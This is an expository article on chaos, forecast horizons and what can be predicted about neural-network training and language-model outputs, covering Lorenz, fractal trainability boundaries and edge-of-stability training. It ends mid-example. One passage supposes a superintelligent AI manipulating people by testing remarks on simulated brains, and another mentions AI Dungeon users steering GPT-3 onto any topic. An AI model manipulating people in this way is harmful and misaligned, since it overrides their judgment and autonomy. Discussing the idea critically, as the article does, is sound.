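# What Can Be Forecast About the Behaviour of Large Learned Systems When Long-Range Prediction Fails

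## What a forecast horizon is and which systems are meant

A forecast horizon is the time after which a forecast of a system's exact state is no better than a guess. The idea comes from meteorology. Forecasters know the physical laws of the atmosphere well but cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon two months from now. Large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, raise a similar problem. Engineers know every rule by which such a network learns and runs, but a tiny change in the numbers it starts from, or in the text a user types, can change what it learns or writes. Researchers want to know which features of its behaviour they can still forecast, and how far ahead.

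### Networks, training and text

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Large language models have billions of weights. The weights start out random, so the network's output is worthless at first. Training is the search for better weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers supply examples with the right answers, a loss function measures how far the network's predictions deviate from them, and an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the loss.

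The most common algorithms are versions of gradient descent. One step of it looks like this:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, and ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The learning rate η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. The computer calculates the slope from a small random batch of the training data, so the order of the data affects the path that the weights take. A training run is one complete training of a network from given starting weights on a given order of data. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including its starting weights and data order, so changing the seed alone changes the path.

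A language model is a network that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score based on the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program uses these to draw the next token at random. The sampling temperature T controls how random the draw is, because the program divides every score by T before computing the probabilities. For example, if there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the program draws the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the higher-scoring token approaches 100%.

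### Three repeated processes

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) identifies three such systems in a single language model.

| Process | State | One unit of time | Outside conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing text through the layers | The internal numbers for every token of the text | One layer | The weights and the input text |
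| Training | All the weights | One update of the weights | The training data and the learning rate |
| Generating text | The whole text so far | One new token | The weights and the sampling temperature |

A transformer, the standard design of language models, represents each token by a long list of numbers. Each layer adds a correction to every list, and a mechanism called attention makes the correction for one token depend on the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model computes scores for the next token from the final list. To generate text, the program appends the chosen token and runs all the layers again on the longer text. Self-play, a conversation between two copies of the same model, is a longer form of generation. An agent, a model that takes actions such as running code, also works by a longer form of generation, but the results of its actions are added to the text too.

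The processes are nested. Each new token requires a full pass through the layers, and so does each training step. Generation leaves the weights unchanged, while training changes them a little at each step and so slowly changes the rule that the other two processes repeat. Stein and Raidl consider only training and, like Farid, treat the weights as the state and the training data as the environment.

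Farid acknowledges that the fit with classical theory is looser than the table may suggest. A pass through the layers ends after between 6 and about 100 steps, so theorems about long-run behaviour do not carry over without change. In training, the data and the learning rate vary, so the rule itself keeps changing. In generation, the text only gets longer, so the state can never return to an earlier value, and researchers use "loop" to mean a repeating pattern in the most recent tokens. In his survey of about 200 papers, Farid marks each parallel with physics as proved in a simplified model, measured in trained networks, or conjectured, and several cells of his table hold only a question mark.

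### Where the horizon comes from

Sensitive dependence means that small differences in starting conditions grow into large differences in outcome. Stein and Raidl give the example of a ball on the peak of a gable roof, where the slightest nudge determines which side it rolls down. In *Early chaos theory*, Ruelle (2014) objects to histories of the idea that begin in 1963 and points out that scientists, including Henri Poincaré, had understood the exponential growth of errors for more than a century.

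In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963) connected this growth with irregular motion. He considered systems that stay within bounds and never settle into a repeating cycle. Once any initial settling-in is over, such a system must at some point come back very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would follow its earlier course from then on and so repeat itself. Since it does not, small differences must grow.

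The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast. It is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states of a system separate, and it is positive when they move apart. If a forecaster's measurement of the present state is off by δ, the error after a time t is roughly δe^(λt). Let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful when

δe^(λt) = Δ

Dividing by δ, taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

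t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is the size of the error a random guess would make, t is the forecast horizon. Because the measurement error δ is inside a logarithm in this formula, each halving of δ adds the same amount of time, ln 2/λ, to the horizon, however small δ already was.

A short calculation shows how quickly a small difference can grow. The logistic map, which biologists have used as a crude model of insect populations, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1−x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02 and so on. Starting from 0.301, the first values are almost the same. By the eighth step, though, the two sequences are at 0.45 and 0.72, so the initial difference of 0.001 has grown to more than a quarter of the whole range.

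The exponent of this map is ln 2, which can be derived from a simpler rule that Lorenz studied in 1963. The rule takes a number M between 0 and 1, doubles it if it is below one half, and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2M. Each step doubles the gap between two nearby values, so λ = ln 2. If x = sin²(πM/2), then one step of the rule for M is one step of the logistic map for x, because sin²(2a) = 4 sin²a (1 − sin²a). The two maps differ only by this change of variable, so they have the same exponent.

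With an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ and a tolerance of 1, the whole range of x, the formula gives a horizon of ln(10¹⁰)/ln 2, or about 33 steps. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1000)/ln 2, or about 10 steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about sixteen digits, which limits the forecast to about 53 steps.

The same arithmetic applies to the atmosphere, on a scale of days. According to Lorenz (1982), meteorologists usually estimate error growth by running their equations from two or more similar starting states, treating one run as the truth and measuring how far another departs from it. Researchers can do the same with a network by training two copies from nearly identical weights. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reports that errors in large computer models of the atmosphere generally doubled in two to four days. Halving the initial measurement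 error would therefore extend a forecast by two to four days, at least while the errors are still small. Larger errors grow more slowly, and eventually level off at the average error of a realistic weather map picked at random.

An average rate can mislead about any single forecast. Stein and Raidl note that the exponent strictly describes infinitely small differences over an infinitely long time, and that a difference of ordinary size may grow much faster over a short period. They prefer to define sensitive dependence by its result, that a small change may eventually make a large difference. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes how errors in weather forecasts hardly grow for a while from some starting states, while from others the forecast becomes worthless almost at once. Forecasters therefore run a set of forecasts, typically 50, from slightly different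 starting states, and the spread among them indicates how far to trust that day's forecast. Two different texts differ by at least one token, so δ can't be made arbitrarily small when it is measured in text. A researcher who wants to apply the formula to text generation has to measure distances between the model's internal numbers instead.

### When better measurement stops helping

Under the formula, a smaller error always lengthens the forecast horizon. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this does not hold for some systems. He considered flows with motion on many scales at once, such as the atmosphere, where storms contain clouds and clouds contain eddies. Errors in the position of a storm double in about three days, errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies double faster still. Errors on the small scales then spread to the large ones.

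Palmer turns the argument into a sum. Suppose that a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms well for 7 days. A bigger computer allows boxes of half the size. If errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days. Another halving adds 1.75 days. Even with infinitely many halvings the total is

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Each halving of the initial error in the logistic map extends the forecast horizon by one step, without limit, whereas here each halving adds half as much as the one before, and the horizon never exceeds two weeks. Lorenz's own estimates of the horizon were about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

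The argument is widely accepted among meteorologists, but nobody has proved it. Palmer points out that it is unknown whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid motion, have this property, and that the question is related to a famous open problem in mathematics. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for the "5/3" spectrum, a distribution of energy across scales that physicists associate with three-dimensional turbulence. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further and reports that, in a two-dimensional fluid, interactions among many moving parts can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

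The earlier, simpler case is probably the better guide for neural networks, because a network has a fixed number of weights and no endless series of smaller scales beneath them. The dispute is still useful because it shows that the number of interacting parts does not determine how predictable a system is. Small errors grow in some large systems and die out in others.

### What survives past the horizon

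In the logistic map discussed earlier, x is below 0.1 about 20.5% of the time over a long run, and this share is the same for almost every starting point.

This follows from the rule for M, which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folds it back. A large number of values spread evenly across the interval stay evenly spread after each step. For almost every start, the share of time M spends in any part of the interval therefore equals the length of that part. And x is below 0.1 exactly when M is below (2/π) arcsin √0.1, or about 0.205. Some starts are exceptions, such as x = 0.75, which stays at 0.75 forever because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. But a start picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

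So a forecaster who cannot predict the value of x at step 60 can still predict its average behaviour over the next million steps, without measuring the starting point. The forecaster does need to know the rule, because changing the 4 to 2.8 makes the sequence settle at about 0.643 and never go below 0.1 again.

Lorenz made this distinction for weather and climate. The 1975 paper defines weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at a particular moment and climate as the statistics of many such states. Lorenz then separated two kinds of climate prediction. Prediction "of the first kind" follows the order of events, for example whether the next winter will be colder than normal. Prediction "of the second kind" concerns how the statistics would differ under different outside conditions, and Lorenz's example is a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Later writers have changed the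 meaning of the first term. The chapter *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* uses it for any problem in which the forecaster starts from an observed state and works forward, which is what most people now mean by it. In this sense, a forecast of x at step 20 from a measured start is of the first kind, while the figure of 0.205 is of the second kind because it follows from the multiplier alone.

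The second kind of forecast is reliable only if the outside conditions lead to a single set of long-run statistics. Lorenz called such systems "transitive". In an "intransitive" system, two or more sets are possible, and chance may determine which one occurs. Lorenz thought it unknown which type the Earth's climate is. He also described an intermediate case, in which one set of statistics lasts for a very long time and then gives way to another, as might happen when an ice age gives way to a warm period. Anyone who samples such a system too briefly will mistake a temporary phase for the permanent average. Similarly, if two random seeds led to neural networks with lasting differences in behaviour, an average from one run would be a poor forecast for the other.

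### Attractors, thresholds and control parameters

An attractor is a state or set of states to which a system returns from many starting points. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging still after almost any push, and hanging still is its attractor. Attractors can also be sets on which the motion never stops. The main example in Lorenz's paper of 1963 is a shallow layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top, which three equations describe in simplified form:

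dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = −XZ + rX − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z is the distortion of the temperature profile from bottom to top. With σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, the circulation reverses direction at irregular intervals, and no two stretches of its history are the same. When Lorenz started the calculation from points far away, the solutions soon reached the same pair of thin surfaces and stayed there. The system will almost certainly be on these surfaces next month, but we cannot forecast where on them it will be.

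A basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to a given attractor. A ship in waves has an upright state and a capsized one, each with its own basin. Farid explains that as the waves grow, the basin of the upright state erodes and its edge can become fractal. A small difference in the ship's starting position can then determine whether it capsizes, well before the upright state disappears.

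A control parameter is a quantity set from outside the system that determines how the system behaves. In the fluid layer, it is the temperature difference between bottom and top, which enters the equations through r. For a neural network, the learning rate and the sampling temperature are natural candidates.

A critical point is the value of a control parameter at which a system changes continuously from one kind of behaviour to another. The fluid layer has one at r = 1. Below this value, the fluid lies still and heat passes through by conduction. Above it, the fluid can circulate steadily in either direction with a strength of √(b(r−1)), which grows smoothly from zero as r rises past 1. With the values of σ and b given earlier, steady circulation becomes unstable once r passes 24.74, which is why Lorenz chose 28.

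A phase transition is an abrupt or qualitative change in collective behaviour as a control parameter passes a threshold. Freezing water is a familiar abrupt example. Another example, which Farid includes among his physical comparisons, is a set of metronomes on a board that can roll. Each metronome has its own natural pace, and the board's small movements pull their rhythms towards one another. In the standard model of such systems, the metronomes tick out of step while the pull is weak and begin to lock together once it exceeds a critical strength, which depends on how much their natural paces differ. Farid found studies of phase transitions in training and in text generation, but none in a pass through the layers. He attributes their absence to the small, fixed number of steps in a pass, which leaves no long run in which a change could become sharp.

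### Three kinds of forecast

All this gives a forecaster three different things to aim at. The fluid layer is a convenient illustration, since it permits all of them.

The most ambitious forecast is of a system's exact path. For the fluid, this is the direction and strength of the circulation at a stated moment. For a network, it is the exact weights after a given number of training steps, or the exact words of a reply. The horizon formula applies directly to these forecasts, and better measurement extends their range only slightly.

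A forecaster can also predict a distribution or an average, such as the share of time that the fluid spends circulating clockwise. Palmer (2006), in the opening chapter of *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, recommends treating all weather and climate prediction as the prediction of probabilities, because the measurements, the models and the outside influences are all uncertain. The best-known forecasts of this type for neural networks are scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate loss or performance to model size, data or compute. Even an accurate average may not be enough to predict a single case. For example, someone who knows that x is below 0.1 about a fifth of the time still can't tell whether it will be below 0.1 at step 60.

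The last thing to forecast is a qualitative end state or change, such as whether the fluid will move at all and at what temperature difference it starts. For a language model, this could be whether a self-play conversation ends in a loop, or at what size a model shows emergence, the abrupt appearance of an ability as model size or training time increases. A forecaster has to know which attractors exist and where the thresholds lie, but can often ignore the details of the starting state. The exception is near the edge of a basin of attraction, where the same tiny differences that ruin the forecast of an exact path can determine which attractor the system reaches.

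## The case that particular outcomes cannot be forecast far ahead

The most sceptical view of forecasting is that nobody can predict far in advance what a particular training run will produce or what a particular conversation will contain. Three arguments support this view: errors grow so fast that better measurement hardly helps, the boundary between two outcomes can be too intricate to locate, and the only way to learn the result of some processes is to run them.

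### Errors that outgrow better measurement

Under the horizon formula, each tenfold gain in accuracy adds only a fixed amount of time to a forecast. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that this limits even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster. It compares three games. Extra intelligence is useless in noughts and crosses, because almost every child learns to force a draw. It helps a great deal in chess, where the best computers have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. To beat a human, a machine would have to react faster or keep the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

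AI Impacts is mainly concerned with predictions about people. The group writes that where neural activity is chaotic, errors typically grow on a timescale of less than a second, so even the best possible simulation of a brain would soon stop matching the original. A superintelligent machine therefore could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of remarks on a simulated copy and choosing the one that works. The group accepts that some brain activity isn't chaotic and that the statistics of a person's behaviour may remain predictable.

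The argument is weaker for predictions about an artificial network. Nobody can measure a brain exactly, but a network is a list of numbers in a computer's memory, so anyone who has the weights can copy them and start with no measurement error. An outsider who sees only the model's replies is closer to the position of the pinball player.

There is also reason to expect errors to grow slowly inside a network, because training depends on it. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slope of the loss, works backwards from the last layer to the first, multiplying by much the same factors by which a small difference in the input grows on its way forward. If every layer multiplied a small difference by 1.1, a hundred layers would multiply it by about 14,000. With a factor of 0.9, only about 1/38,000 of it would be left. The early layers would then receive corrections far too large or far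 too small to be useful. The programmer Bram Cohen argues on his blog that today's networks therefore rely critically on not having sensitive dependence. Farid describes supporting calculations for wide networks with random starting weights. Very deep networks of this kind can be trained only near the critical point between shrinking and growing differences, where the factor is 1.

This reply covers a single pass through the layers, but a long text takes thousands. Cohen makes an exception for the step in which a language model picks one word from several candidates, because a small difference there can become a large one. The calculations also describe untrained networks. Farid measured Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that training made each layer stretch small differences more. Training also made the directions of stretching less aligned from one layer to the next, which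 limits how far the stretching can build up.

### Outcomes with a fractal boundary

Predicting which of several end states a system will reach can require very accurate knowledge of its starting point, even if the forecaster doesn't try to predict the exact path. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that this is common in systems with several attractors. Physicists call the problem final-state sensitivity.

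Aguirre, Viana and Sanjuán (2009), in *Fractal structures in nonlinear dynamics*, explain how to measure uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting point to within a distance ε. The outcome is certain if the point is further than ε from the boundary between two basins of attraction, but if it is nearer, the system could end up in either basin. Let f(ε) be the share of starting points whose outcome is uncertain.

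To see how f depends on ε, cover the boundary with small boxes of side ε. In a space of N dimensions, each box has a volume of ε^N. The number of boxes needed grows as ε^(−D), where D is the dimension of the boundary. Multiplying the two gives

f(ε) ∝ ε^(N−D) = ε^α, with α = N − D

An ordinary curve in a plane has a dimension of 1, so α = 1, and halving the error halves the uncertain share. A fractal boundary in a plane shows new detail at every magnification and can have any dimension between 1 and 2. As D approaches 2, α approaches zero, and extra precision barely reduces the uncertain share.

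If α = 0.1, the forecaster must reduce ε by a factor of 2^(1/0.1) = 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to halve the uncertain share. *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) points out that cutting the share to a tenth requires a ten-billionfold gain in precision. The paper also reports a boundary with α of about 0.07, where halving the share requires a gain of about 21,000-fold.

Aguirre and colleagues describe a simple way in which such a boundary can arise. A rectangle of starting points lies between two attractors, one to its left and one to its right. At each step, the system's rule stretches the rectangle and folds it into an S laid across its old position. If the original rectangle is divided into seven vertical strips, then after one step strips 1 and 5 stick out on the left and go to the left attractor, strips 3 and 7 go to the right one, and strips 2, 4 and 6 land back inside the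 rectangle. The next step divides each of these three into seven in the same way, so every undecided strip, however thin, contains points that will go to each attractor. If all the strips are equally wide, the share of points still undecided after n steps is (3/7)^n, and the strips at that stage have a width of 7^(−n). The share is therefore the width raised to the power α = 1 − ln 3/ln 7, or about 0.44.

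McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) concluded that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (Lamb and Le, 2025) describes a recent example using two simplified models of biological neurons. At the chosen settings, each neuron alone fires in a regular rhythm. When Lamb and Le connected them with electrical links of unequal strength, the pair either settled into a repeating pattern or fired chaotically, depending on their starting state. The pair settled from starting voltages of 1.0 and 0.98 but fired chaotically from 1.0 and 0.5. The boundary between the starting states that lead to each outcome is fractal, even though the system has only four variables.

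Prediction is even harder when a basin is "riddled", meaning that every point in it has points of another basin arbitrarily close by. Measuring the starting state to any finite precision then can't guarantee a correct prediction of the outcome. Aguirre and colleagues note that riddled basins occur in systems with a special symmetry.

The exponent α describes how fast the uncertain share falls with better precision, but not how large the share is to begin with. A fractal boundary may be confined to a small region of the space, with most starting points far from it. A forecaster therefore needs to know where the boundary is before concluding that a particular forecast is hopeless.

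### Learning rates at the edge of failure

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, looked for a fractal boundary between training that converges and training that diverges. Mathematicians draw the Mandelbrot set, the best-known fractal, by repeating the rule z → z² + c from z = 0 and marking the values of c for which z stays bounded. Gradient descent also repeats a rule, and it can also converge or diverge.

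Sohl-Dickstein used a small network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 neurons and a single output. It had 272 weights, and he trained it on 272 random inputs with random labels. He gave each of the two layers its own learning rate and tested a fine grid of learning-rate pairs, always with the same starting weights and data. Each run lasted 500 steps, or sometimes 1,000. He coloured converging runs blue and diverging runs red, then zoomed in on the boundary between them about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time. Every image had 4,096 by 4,096 points. He stopped when rounding errors in the computation began to distort the picture.

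New detail kept appearing as the scale shrank by a factor of more than ten billion. The result held in all six of his set-ups, which included two different nonlinear functions, a network with no nonlinear function, and training on a single example. In another, he replaced one of the learning rates on the grid with the average of the starting weights. The pattern also appeared when he trained on random batches of 16 examples, which surprised him because he would have expected the randomness to blur the finest structure.

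The dimensions he measured ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, according to the summary in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025). The learning rates form a plane, so α = 2 − D, which gives values from 0.83 down to 0.02. Halving the share of learning-rate pairs with an uncertain result takes a little more than twice the precision when α is 0.83, and 2⁵⁰ times the precision, or about a million billion, when α is 0.02.

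Later work suggests that the effect can arise in systems simpler than a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) describes experiments that added a cosine ripple to simple loss functions. The boundary became fractal once the ripple was strong enough to make the loss non-convex, meaning that its graph no longer curved upwards everywhere. Farid found that step sizes at which training succeeds are interleaved with step sizes at which it diverges in a small transformer.

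Torkamandi's experiment used a larger transformer, with 95,973 weights, trained to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare. It had one learning rate for the attention layers and another for everything else. The dimension of the boundary was between 1.54 and 1.98, depending on the region. These figures are harder to interpret than Sohl-Dickstein's because the test for success was stricter. A run counted as converged only if its final loss was low, steady and clearly below its early loss. One run that scored slightly below zero, and so counted as a failure, still produced English words such as "the" and "that". Near such a cut-off, a tiny change in learning rate could change how a run was classified without greatly changing what the network had learned.

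Both researchers found boundaries that are hard to locate, but neither found that training is unpredictable everywhere. Torkamandi's map has a region of stable convergence inside the jagged border. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify, and he points out that others must be smooth. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is almost zero, only the output layer learns, and a known formula describes the whole run. But he also notes that the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability, so engineers who search for them may well come close to the boundary.

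This evidence is indirect for forecasting what a chatbot will do. It concerns whether small networks train successfully. It does not show that two networks that both train successfully will behave differently.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after many steps with much less work than carrying out the steps. His best-known example is Rule 30, which produces rows of black and white cells, each from the row before. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour is black and both the cell itself and its right neighbour are white, or if its left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two is black. When the first row has a single black cell, the colours in the column below that cell look random. Nobody has found a much quicker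 way to learn the millionth colour in that column than to work through the rows.

Irreducibility is different from sensitive dependence. The logistic map with multiplier 4 is sensitive but has a shortcut:

x(t) = sin²(2^t arcsin √x(0))

Someone who knew the starting value exactly could use this formula to jump to any step. Rule 30 still has to be computed step by step, even though its starting state is known exactly. Irreducibility is therefore the more serious argument against forecasting neural networks, because engineers can inspect every number in them.

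Stein and Raidl reach a related conclusion by another route. They ask why researchers with full access to the learning process still don't understand it, a condition they call learning opacity, and they trace it to three properties of training:

- **Feedback.** The change in each weight depends on the slope of the loss, the slope depends on all the weights, and every change in a weight alters the slope again. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers struggle to find a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop. They have to run the training, watch what happens and generalise from repeated experiments.
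- **Sensitivity to the starting weights.** In one study they cite, altering the random distribution from which the starting weights came changed the test error by up to 12%. In another, a similar alteration determined whether the network trained at all.
- **Sensitivity to the data.** In a third study, a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

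Removing these properties would change how networks learn, so Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

Stein and Raidl's evidence on starting weights is the weakest part of the case. Altering the distribution from which the weights are drawn is a bigger intervention than changing the seed, and they concede that people may disagree about whether it counts as small. More generally, the lack of a known formula doesn't prove that none exists. Computer scientists have proved that some problems require a minimum amount of computation, but there is no such proof for the training of an ordinary language model. Stein and Raidl themselves think that a coarser description might be more manageable than one of every weight. Farid reports one such description, an equation for the time-averaged path of the weights, which predicts the loss curves of real networks even though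 the individual steps oscillate.

Even where no shortcut exists, engineers can forecast what a trained model will do by running copies of it first. Meteorologists have only one atmosphere, but Farid points out that researchers can run a model millions of times and observe it completely. For instance, before a company lets an agent work on a real server, it can run copies on a replica and see what they do. This kind of forecast doesn't require understanding why the model acts as it does.

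Running a copy of a system in advance shows exactly what the system will do only if the copy receives the same input, makes the same random draws and has the same rounding errors in its arithmetic. A company can fix the random draws, but it can't know what a user will type next month. The advance run also takes as much computation as the event it is meant to predict. That is a small amount for a single reply, but for a large training run it would double the bill, and the advance run would already have produced the trained model. Anyone who wants a forecast before paying for the full run has to rely on smaller or shorter runs, which may not behave like the full one.

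None of the three arguments rules out forecasts of averages. About half of the cells computed so far in Rule 30's central column are black. Nobody has proved that this continues for ever, but "about half" is still a sensible forecast for the next million cells, and it doesn't require computing any of them.

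## The case that averages can be forecast when single paths cannot

A more moderate view is that averages over many outcomes can be forecast, even though single outcomes far ahead cannot. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied this view to language models in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that a model's general performance improves predictably with scale, while its specific abilities and the uses people find for it come as surprises.

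General performance here means the loss on a broad mix of text. When developers increase model size, data and computing power together, this loss falls along a smooth curve, with only tiny deviations over several orders of magnitude. Specific abilities can improve much more abruptly. In the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI released in 2020, every model with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A model with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Users also caused surprises. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players found that the right inputs would make it discuss any topic.

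Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's individual abilities to the weather on a single day, and its loss to a seasonal average, which is easier to predict. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, and any one ability affects only a few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem. If the model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to 0, its overall loss would fall by only 0.00005. The group thinks predictable loss makes a large model a safer investment, so companies build it without being able to anticipate everything it will do once people use it.

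### Why averages are easier

Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose that an agent succeeds at 30% of its attempts at some task. Nobody can say whether the next attempt will succeed, but the share of successes in n independent attempts typically differs from 30% by

√(0.3 × 0.7 / n)

That is 4.6 percentage points for 100 attempts and 0.46 points for 10,000.

The cancellation is much weaker if the attempts share a cause, such as a faulty tool that they all use. If any two attempts have a correlation of ρ, the typical deviation becomes

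√(0.21 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n])

The first term in the brackets doesn't shrink as n grows. With a correlation of 0.01, the deviation never falls below 4.6 points, so ten million attempts give an average no more precise than 100 independent ones would.

Averages over time need another explanation, because each state of a deterministic system depends on the one before. In the logistic map, stretching and folding spread the values in the same way from almost every starting point. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues more generally that chaos destroys most information about a system's details and leaves a few summary quantities.

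His example is a row of balls on an ideal billiard table, with no friction and perfectly elastic collisions. A player shoots the first ball along the row, but the angle is wrong by Δθ. If the balls are a distance L apart, the first ball is off by about LΔθ when it reaches the second. The second ball moves off along the line between the two centres. These are 2R apart at contact, where R is the radius of a ball, so its angle is wrong by about LΔθ/2R. After n collisions the error is

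(L/2R)ⁿ Δθ

If the balls are ten diameters apart, each collision multiplies the error by 10. An error of a millionth of a radian grows to a tenth of a radian after five collisions, which is about enough to miss the next ball.

But the collisions do not change the total energy, so an error in measuring the energy stays the same size. Eventually a forecaster can usefully know only the energy, the number of balls and the size of the table. The corresponding quantities for an ideal gas, its energy, number of molecules and volume, determine its temperature and pressure.

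The information about the details still exists, because the ideal table is deterministic and its motion is reversible. But the balls' later positions depend on ever more distant decimal places of the starting angle, which nobody measured. Wentworth extends the argument from time to distance. When two people talk, collisions in the air between them wipe out the details of each molecule's motion, but the pattern of sound survives.

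Wentworth expects most dynamical systems to behave like this, but he treats the number of surviving quantities as an empirical question. A summary of a gas would be useless if it needed almost as many numbers as there are molecules. The argument also doesn't identify the surviving quantities in a neural network. Gradient descent does not conserve energy, and some small details persist. Cells copy genes almost exactly, so a tiny difference in one molecule can matter many generations later. A computer stores the text of a conversation exactly, so a name in the first message can affect a much later reply. Researchers therefore have to find the useful averages case by case. Their clearest success so far is with the path the weights take in training.

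### The stability limit

Consider the loss L(u) = ½λu², where u is the distance of a weight from its best value and λ is the curvature of the loss. In this section λ always means curvature, not the Lyapunov exponent. The slope is λu, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

u → u − ηλu = (1 − ηλ)u

After t steps, the distance is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its original value. It shrinks only if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. For positive curvature, this means

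λ < 2/η

With a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature limit is 200. At a curvature of 150 the factor is −0.5, so each step moves the weight to the other side of its best value and halves its distance from it. At 200 the factor is −1, and the weight alternates forever between two points at the same distance from the best value. At 210 the factor is −1.1, and the distance grows 117-fold in 50 steps.

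The same factor multiplies the gap between two runs that start from slightly different weights. On this simple loss, nearby runs therefore separate exponentially once the curvature exceeds 2/η.

A real network's loss has a different curvature in each direction its weights can move. The largest of these curvatures, called the sharpness, determines whether small steps are stable. Traditional theory suggested that training could work only if the sharpness stayed below 2/η, where η is the step size.

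### Training at the edge of stability

Experiments published in 2021 contradicted this. Networks trained by gradient descent typically reach the limit and then stay near it, a condition called the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained a vision transformer, which processes images, on part of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The learning rate was 0.01, so the limit was 200.

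The sharpness rose steadily and reached 200 around step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce along the sharpest direction in widening swings, and the loss went up. In the simple loss above, the swings would have grown without end, but here the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the swings died down. Then the sharpness rose again. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over the long run.

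To see why the sharpness drops, picture the weights bouncing between the walls of a valley that is narrower in some places than in others. Let w̄ be the midpoint of the bounce, e the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along it. The slope at the actual position is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xe) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xλe + ½x²∇λ

The first term is the slope at the midpoint. The second changes sign with x and drives the bouncing. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both walls. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the third term moves the weights against ∇λ, which lowers the curvature. The bouncing therefore pushes the weights towards a wider part of the valley, and doubling the width of the swing makes this push four times as strong.

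Researchers still don't know why sharpness tends to rise. The exact pattern of bounces is also hard to predict because, as Cohen and colleagues write, it is highly sensitive to starting conditions even when only one direction is unstable. With k unstable directions, the number of interacting quantities grows as k², and the motion is often chaotic.

### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues left the individual bounces aside and looked for an equation for the average path. They call it the central flow. Its derivation starts by averaging the slope over a period that is long compared with a bounce but short compared with the whole training run. The average of x is zero, so the second term vanishes. The average of x² is not zero. If σ² stands for this average, the midpoint moves according to

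dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇λ(w)]

One unit of t is one training step. The equation describes ordinary descent plus a steady push towards lower curvature.

The remaining problem is to find σ² without following the bounces. Cohen and colleagues use the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/η. If it stays exactly there, its rate of change is zero:

dλ/dt = −η∇λ·∇L − ½ησ²‖∇λ‖² = 0

Solving for σ² gives

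σ² = −2(∇λ·∇L)/‖∇λ‖²

The bounces are just large enough to cancel the rise in sharpness that ordinary descent would cause. If ordinary descent would lower the sharpness instead, σ² is zero and the weights leave the edge.

A small example shows the balance at work. It simplifies one from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, by leaving out a term that makes the fluctuations die down:

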